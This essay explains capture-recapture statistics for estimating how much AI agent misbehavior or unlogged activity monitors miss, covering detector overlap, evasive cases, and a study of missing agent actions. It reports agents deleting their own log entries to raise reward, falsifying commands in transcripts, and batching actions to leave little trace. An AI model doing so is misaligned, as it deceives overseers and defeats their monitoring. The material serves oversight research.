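Suppose N cases of misbehavior occur. Detector A catches each with probability p₁, and detector B independently catches each with probability p₂. On average, A finds n₁ = Np₁ cases, B finds n₂ = Np₂, and m = Np₁p₂ cases appear on both lists. As Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) show in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, the two probabilities then cancel out:

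n₁ × n₂ / m = (Np₁ × Np₂) / (Np₁p₂) = N

An analyst can therefore estimate N without knowing how good either detector is. Suppose there are 100 crude cases, of which A finds 60, B finds 50, and both find 30. B found half of A's cases, so B's 50 cases should be about half of the total, which gives an estimate of 100. The detectors found 80 different cases between them, so both missed about 20.

Error seeding uses the same formula, with planted errors in place of marked animals. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports that Basin removed the need to plant errors by treating those a first tester found as the marked ones.

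The formula breaks down if the lists have nothing in common, because it divides by zero. It also tends to give estimates that are too high when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the 100 crude cases, this gives 99, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 115.

Chapman's formula always produces an estimate, but it may be uninformative. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to reviews of AI-assisted work in which one reviewer found no defects and another found 12. The estimated total is 12, because when one list is empty the formula returns the length of the other, however many defects both reviewers missed.

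### Adding evasive cases

Now suppose there are also 100 evasive cases. The table shows the expected results if each detector catches 5% of them, and if neither detector can catch any.

| Cases | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crude | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 crude, 100 evasive (5% caught by each) | 65 | 55 | 30.25 | 118 | 200 |
| 100 crude, 100 evasive (none caught) | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 200 |

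In the middle row, the detectors find about 90 different cases and miss 110, but the estimate implies that they missed only 28. The 95% interval would run from about 98 to 138, so it would exclude the true total. In the bottom row, the evasive cases don't affect the lists, so the estimate would be 100 however many of them there were.

The error depends on how the two detection probabilities vary together across cases. With E for an average over all real cases, as before, the estimate is approximately:

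N × E[p₁]E[p₂] / (E[p₁]E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂))

If the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the middle row, E[p₁]E[p₂] is 0.089 and the covariance is 0.062, so the estimate is 118 when the true count is 200.

If either A or B caught every case with the same probability, the covariance would be zero and the estimate would be right on average, however badly the other detector did on evasive cases.

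The estimate can also be too high. Suppose A catches 60% of crude cases and 5% of evasive ones, while B catches 5% of crude cases and 50% of evasive ones. They still find 65 and 55 cases, but only 5.5 in common. The estimate is then 650, although there are only 200 cases. This could happen if one monitor reads agents' reasoning, another reads network traffic, and most misbehavior shows up in only one of them.

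Separate estimates for crude and evasive cases would help if there were enough data. But if there are 100 evasive cases and each detector has a 5% chance of catching each one, there is a 78% chance that the two detectors have no catches in common. If each detector catches five evasive cases and none are the same, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 35 instead of 100.

### What has to be true of the lists

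The two-list estimate depends on four assumptions. The first is that both detectors had a chance to catch the same set of cases, which statisticians call a closed population. If neither detector covers some of a company's agents, the estimate leaves out those agents' misbehavior. If the detectors cover different agents, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

Analysts must also match incidents across the two lists exactly. If they fail to match 10 of the 30 shared crude cases, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. Matching is easy when both detectors flag the same transcript, but harder when one list comes from transcripts and the other from complaints.

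False positives have a similar effect, because a false alarm on one list usually has no counterpart on the other. Ecologists face this problem when they identify animals by their DNA. A laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which makes the population look larger than it is.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this error on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, most of which AI wrote. They estimated how often one file in the proof uses a result from another, based on the overlap between two lists of these uses. One list came from the compiled proof, which records these uses and so also gave the true number. The other came from searching the source text, which produced some false matches. The estimate was 1.22 times the true number with a simple search, in which 81.8%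 of the matches were real, and 1.14 times with a better search, in which 87.4% were real.

These ratios follow from algebra. When one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true count divided by the share of entries on the other list that are real. The searches found only 16% and 45% of the real uses, but this did not affect the result. If half of a monitor's flags were false positives, the estimate would double, and two such monitors would quadruple it if they never raised the same false alarm. Reviewers therefore have to check the flagged cases before anyone compares the lists.

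The remaining assumptions are that the lists are independent and that all cases are equally easy to catch. Lists become dependent when some cases are easier to catch than others, as in the table. They can also be dependent because an alert from one detector leads people to a case that they then report themselves, or because two monitors built from the same model make the same mistakes. If a monitor has flagged everything that employees flagged, as OpenAI's had, then m equals n₂ and the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing.

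Lists can also be negatively dependent, meaning that an item on one is less likely to be on the other. Takamatsu and colleagues extracted citations from mathematics textbooks in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations they found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who has used one doesn't need the other. This small overlap made the estimated total too high.

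### Three or more detectors

With more detectors, the pattern of catches contains some information about how much cases differ. The statistician Anne Chao used this to derive a lower bound. If k detectors find S different cases, including f₁ that exactly one detector caught and f₂ that exactly two caught, then on average:

N ≥ S + ((k − 1)/k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula assumes that each case has its own probability p of being caught, the same for all k detectors. The expected numbers of cases caught by zero, one and two detectors then depend, respectively, on the averages of (1 − p)ᵏ, p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ and p²(1 − p)ᵏ⁻². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the second average can't exceed the product of the other two, which sets a minimum for the number of cases that no detector caught.

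Suppose five detectors each catch 50% of 100 crude cases and 5% of 100 evasive ones. Together they find about 120 cases, of which 36 are caught by exactly one detector and 33 by exactly two. The lower bound on the total is then 135, which is correct because the true total is 200. But the detectors missed about 80 cases, and the bound accounts for only 15 of them. Cases that no detector could catch would not make the bound wrong, because they would only raise the true total.

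The bound holds on average but not in every sample. When Briand and colleagues used one of Chao's formulas and two inspectors' reports to estimate the number of defects in software documents, one estimate was about four times the true number. In 29% of cases, the formula gave no estimate. The bound can also fail if detectors specialize in different kinds of cases.

Log-linear models take another approach and allow some dependence between detectors. They describe the logarithm of the expected number of cases in each pattern of catches as a sum of terms, with one for each detector and others for groups of detectors that tend to catch the same cases. Three detectors produce seven visible patterns, but the full model has eight unknown quantities. Analysts usually set the term for all three detectors together to zero. The number of cases that nobody caught is then:

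n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

Here n₁₁₀, for example, is the number of cases that A and B caught and C missed. Suppose C catches 50% of the crude cases and 5% of the evasive ones. Adding it to A and B raises the number of cases found from 90 to 104 and the estimated total from 118 to 130, but the true total is 200. The model allows for dependence between each pair of detectors but leaves out the dependence among all three that the evasive cases create.

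### The same lists fit many totals

More data would not solve this problem. In the example with 100 crude cases, both detectors caught 30, only A caught another 30 and only B caught 20. To get a total from these three counts, the analyst has to assume how strongly the lists depend on each other. The table expresses this dependence as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent, and a higher one means B is more likely to catch a case if A caught it.

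| Assumed odds ratio | Cases both missed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 |
| 6 | 120 | 200 |

Every row fits the three numbers perfectly, so the total is what statisticians call "not identified". Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this holds for any number of lists. Models that fit the recorded cases equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, because their assumptions about the unrecorded cases differ.

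Adding lists changes the assumption but does not remove it. With three lists, the usual log-linear model assumes that A and B are as closely associated among cases C missed as among cases C caught. With four, the assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and few people could judge whether it is plausible. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend not publishing an estimate if nobody can justify an assumption for the data.

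Four lists of civilians who died in the 1999 Kosovo war, which together contain 4,400 deaths, show how much the estimated total depends on assumptions about overlap. Two of the lists came from interviews by Human Rights Watch and the American Bar Association. Assuming those two are independent gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, while the usual log-linear assumption gives 16,941. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so its list may have overlapped with the bar association's more than by chance. An odds ratio of about 1.4 between those two lists would raise the lower estimate to 12,942.

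Planted cases could help an AI company choose a row of the table. Suppose it plants 100 cases, of which A catches 60, B catches 50, and both catch 40. Both miss 30, so the odds ratio is 6. If the same ratio applied to real misbehavior, the total would be 200. But this assumes that the two detectors fail together as often on planted cases as on real ones.

### What happened in software inspection

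Software engineers have tried the method on defects in documents since 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects remain. The conditions suit the method fairly well, since everyone reads the same text and the defects don't adapt to the inspectors. In the earliest study, the true number of defects was unknown, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

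Briand and colleagues tested the method in 1997 on eight documents with known defects, including a 17-page specification for a cash machine that contained 29. The inspectors were software professionals at NASA. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of a given size from its inspectors, then compared the teams' estimates with the actual number of defects.

The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough to be useful, and even the best one for teams of three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the recommended models, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, were typically off by 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences in inspectors' skill helped much less, which suggests that differences between defects were the main source of error.

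Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried correcting estimates by the method's measured error on earlier documents, but found that this approach has theoretical limitations, which the data confirmed.

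The estimates can also err in either direction. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used requirements documents from a student project, and its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Walia and Carver still found them useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, which requires less precision than counting the remaining defects.

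Engineers do not seem to have adopted the method widely. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most software engineering research on the method had evaluated it, and that the field still needed experience of applying it. Padberg (2002) said in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* that studies had shown the existing estimates to be far too unreliable.

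This is a discouraging precedent for AI monitoring, because few companies are likely to have four detectors that are as independent of each other as four human readers. Running the same model four times with different instructions would not provide that independence.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

The most careful test of capture-recapture on AI agents, Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), estimates how many actions are missing from the agents' logs. Theodoro knew of no earlier work that used the method for this. It measures gaps in the record, not misbehavior, and most unlogged actions are presumably harmless. But a monitor that relies on logs can't review an action missing from all of them.

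The main experiment replayed recorded sessions in which AI agents had worked through tickets. A central program kept a complete ledger of the actions, which the estimator never saw. The estimator used three incomplete records:

- telemetry from the programs that sent the agents' requests
- access logs from the servers that received them
- the end state, meaning what had changed by the end of the run and which messages had gone out

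Partway through each run, the experiment killed the two relays that delivered the telemetry and the access logs, then restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Both kinds of log therefore lost records from the same period. The end state had different gaps, because it did not show actions that a later action had overwritten or undone. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three records.

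Theodoro chose the estimator before the main runs. It combines telemetry and access logs into one list, uses the end state as the other, and applies the two-list formula. This works even if the two logs lose the same records, as long as the end state misses actions independently of them. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true count.

| Runs | Interval contained the true count |
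|---|---|
| 277 that passed the integrity checks | 269 (97%) |
| All 300, counting the 23 excluded runs as failures | 269 (90%) |
| All 300, scoring the 20 excluded runs that had full records | 288 (96%) |
| The same 277, without the end state | 10 (4%) |

Theodoro had set a target of at least 90% interval coverage, after allowing for chance, and the 277 runs met it. Counting excluded runs as failures made the result too close to 90% to tell whether it met the target. Most exclusions seem to have happened because the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or was low on battery, so that result probably understates how well the method worked.

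The typical estimate was off by about 4 actions, while a count of the distinct actions in the three records was typically off by 22. Chapman's formula was about as accurate as the chosen estimator, but its ordinary interval contained the truth in only 250 of the 277 runs. That interval is calculated as if each record were lost separately, but an outage removes many at once.

Estimates made without the end state were too low by an average of 54 actions. The telemetry and access logs had failed together, so their agreement was little help in estimating how many actions both had missed. Adding a second log barely improved the estimates until there was also a record that failed for different reasons.

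### How the count fails

In four earlier studies, Theodoro used live agents with complete logs, then removed records in simulation. When all actions were equally likely to go missing, interval coverage was about 0.95. When loss was a fifth higher for actions that the end state could not show, coverage fell to 0.187. The intervals barely widened, so an analyst would have had no warning. A repeat with different random losses gave coverage of 0.254.

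When the difference in loss was much larger, interval coverage recovered to 0.907, but only because the intervals had become too wide to be useful. Their average width was about 1,900 actions, compared with 39 when loss was equal.

Evasive misbehavior could easily produce this pattern. An agent trying to hide something would have the most reason to delete log entries for actions that left no other trace. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted their own log entries when asked, and sometimes without being asked when doing so raised their reward.

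Interval coverage also fell when the analysis matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, to 0.893 for office tasks and 0.401 for infrastructure tasks. Exact identifiers restored both to about 0.95. Forging a twentieth of the lines in all three records reduced coverage to zero, even with identifiers. Forged records are a practical concern because OpenAI's agents had already found a way to falsify commands in their transcripts.

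Agents can also act in ways that leave little detail in the logs. In one study, the agent could use a tool that ran many operations from a single script, which the logs recorded as one call. The agent took 86% of its actions this way, and interval coverage fell to 0.759. With another model, coverage fell to 0.200.

From these results, Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

1. No trusted counter of all actions is available. If there is one, the auditor should read it instead.
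2. Analysts can match records exactly.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One record is of a different kind from the others.
5. Actions that the other logs lost together are as visible in that record as the rest.
6. The interval allows for losing records in blocks.

An auditor has to check these conditions by examining how the logging system works, because a failure doesn't show in the estimate. The fifth condition is the hardest to check. In the main experiment, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the condition held well on average. But Theodoro could make this comparison only because the ledger listed the missing actions.

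The close match also depended on when outages happened within a session. The end state showed 44% of actions from the first fifth of a session and 81% of those from the last fifth. Sessions started at different times, so an outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end. If all the sessions had started together, an outage could have removed mostly early actions, and the estimate would have been too low.

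This is good evidence that the method can count accidental losses in a suitable system. However, all the data were synthetic, the main experiment used one setup, and many of its runs shared sessions, so they provide less certainty than 277 independent runs would. Nothing in the study tried to hide an action. In one earlier study, an agent was told how its actions would be counted and asked to make the count too low, but Theodoro calls this a weak adversary.

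### Other estimates from AI output

A few projects have applied related methods to language model output. Theodoro mentions one that uses several kinds of AI security review to estimate how complete an audit is, and another that uses AI judges to estimate the number of labeling errors in a dataset. The intervals in the labeling project were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) estimates how many more brands and websites a model might name after repeated questions. It does not claim to list all the model's possible answers.

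For the German wiki incident, *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) estimates how many separate evaluation runs, or episodes, wrote to the wiki. This is an estimate of a hidden population of agents, but it doesn't come from overlapping detectors. The 3,103 user names were a poor guide to the number of episodes because agents changed names freely, but each episode had received a random fictitious date, which many agents used to identify themselves.

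If n episodes each draw one of 365 dates at random, the expected number of different dates is:

365 × (1 − (364/365)ⁿ)

The wiki contained 332 different dates after corrections, which implies about 876 episodes. Other methods gave totals of roughly 800 to 1,400. As a check, Lütje also used one of Chao's estimators, which put the number of possible dates at 365.3. This is almost exactly right, but it does not prove that every date was equally likely.

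The estimate works because the evaluation software assigned the dates, apparently regardless of how the agents behaved. But it covers only episodes that left a date on the wiki, so it misses any agent that wrote nothing or wrote without identifying itself.

### When the overlap gives a count, a bound or nothing

The most reliable way to get a count is to use a random audit as one of the lists. Random selection keeps the monitor's strengths and weaknesses from affecting which transcripts the auditors read. Suppose a monitor has caught 400 real cases in a million transcripts. Auditors read 10,000 of those transcripts chosen at random, including flagged ones, and find 14 cases, 4 of which the monitor had caught. The two-list estimate is 400 × 14/4, or 1,400 cases in total.

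With an overlap of only four, the 95% interval runs from about 700 to 4,800, so a useful count would take far more reading. The estimate would also be too low if the auditors failed to recognize the same cases that the monitor missed.

Two monitors that read the same transcripts and share blind spots can give at best a lower bound on the number of cases, and only after reviewers remove the false positives and match the cases correctly. Their lists give no upper limit. The bottom of the interval is a safer minimum than the estimate itself, but it may add little to what the company already knows. In the example with 200 cases, the detectors had found about 90, and the bottom of the interval was 98.

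If the lists might be positively or negatively dependent, the estimate could be too low or too high, and the only safe minimum is the number of distinct confirmed cases. Public records of AI incidents have this problem. A news story may prompt a company to disclose an incident, which increases the overlap between press reports and disclosures, but journalists may ignore an incident that a company has already described, which reduces the overlap. Vague descriptions also make incidents hard to match across lists. Incidents that nobody recognized as AI misbehavior would be missing from every list, so comparing the lists could not show how many there were.
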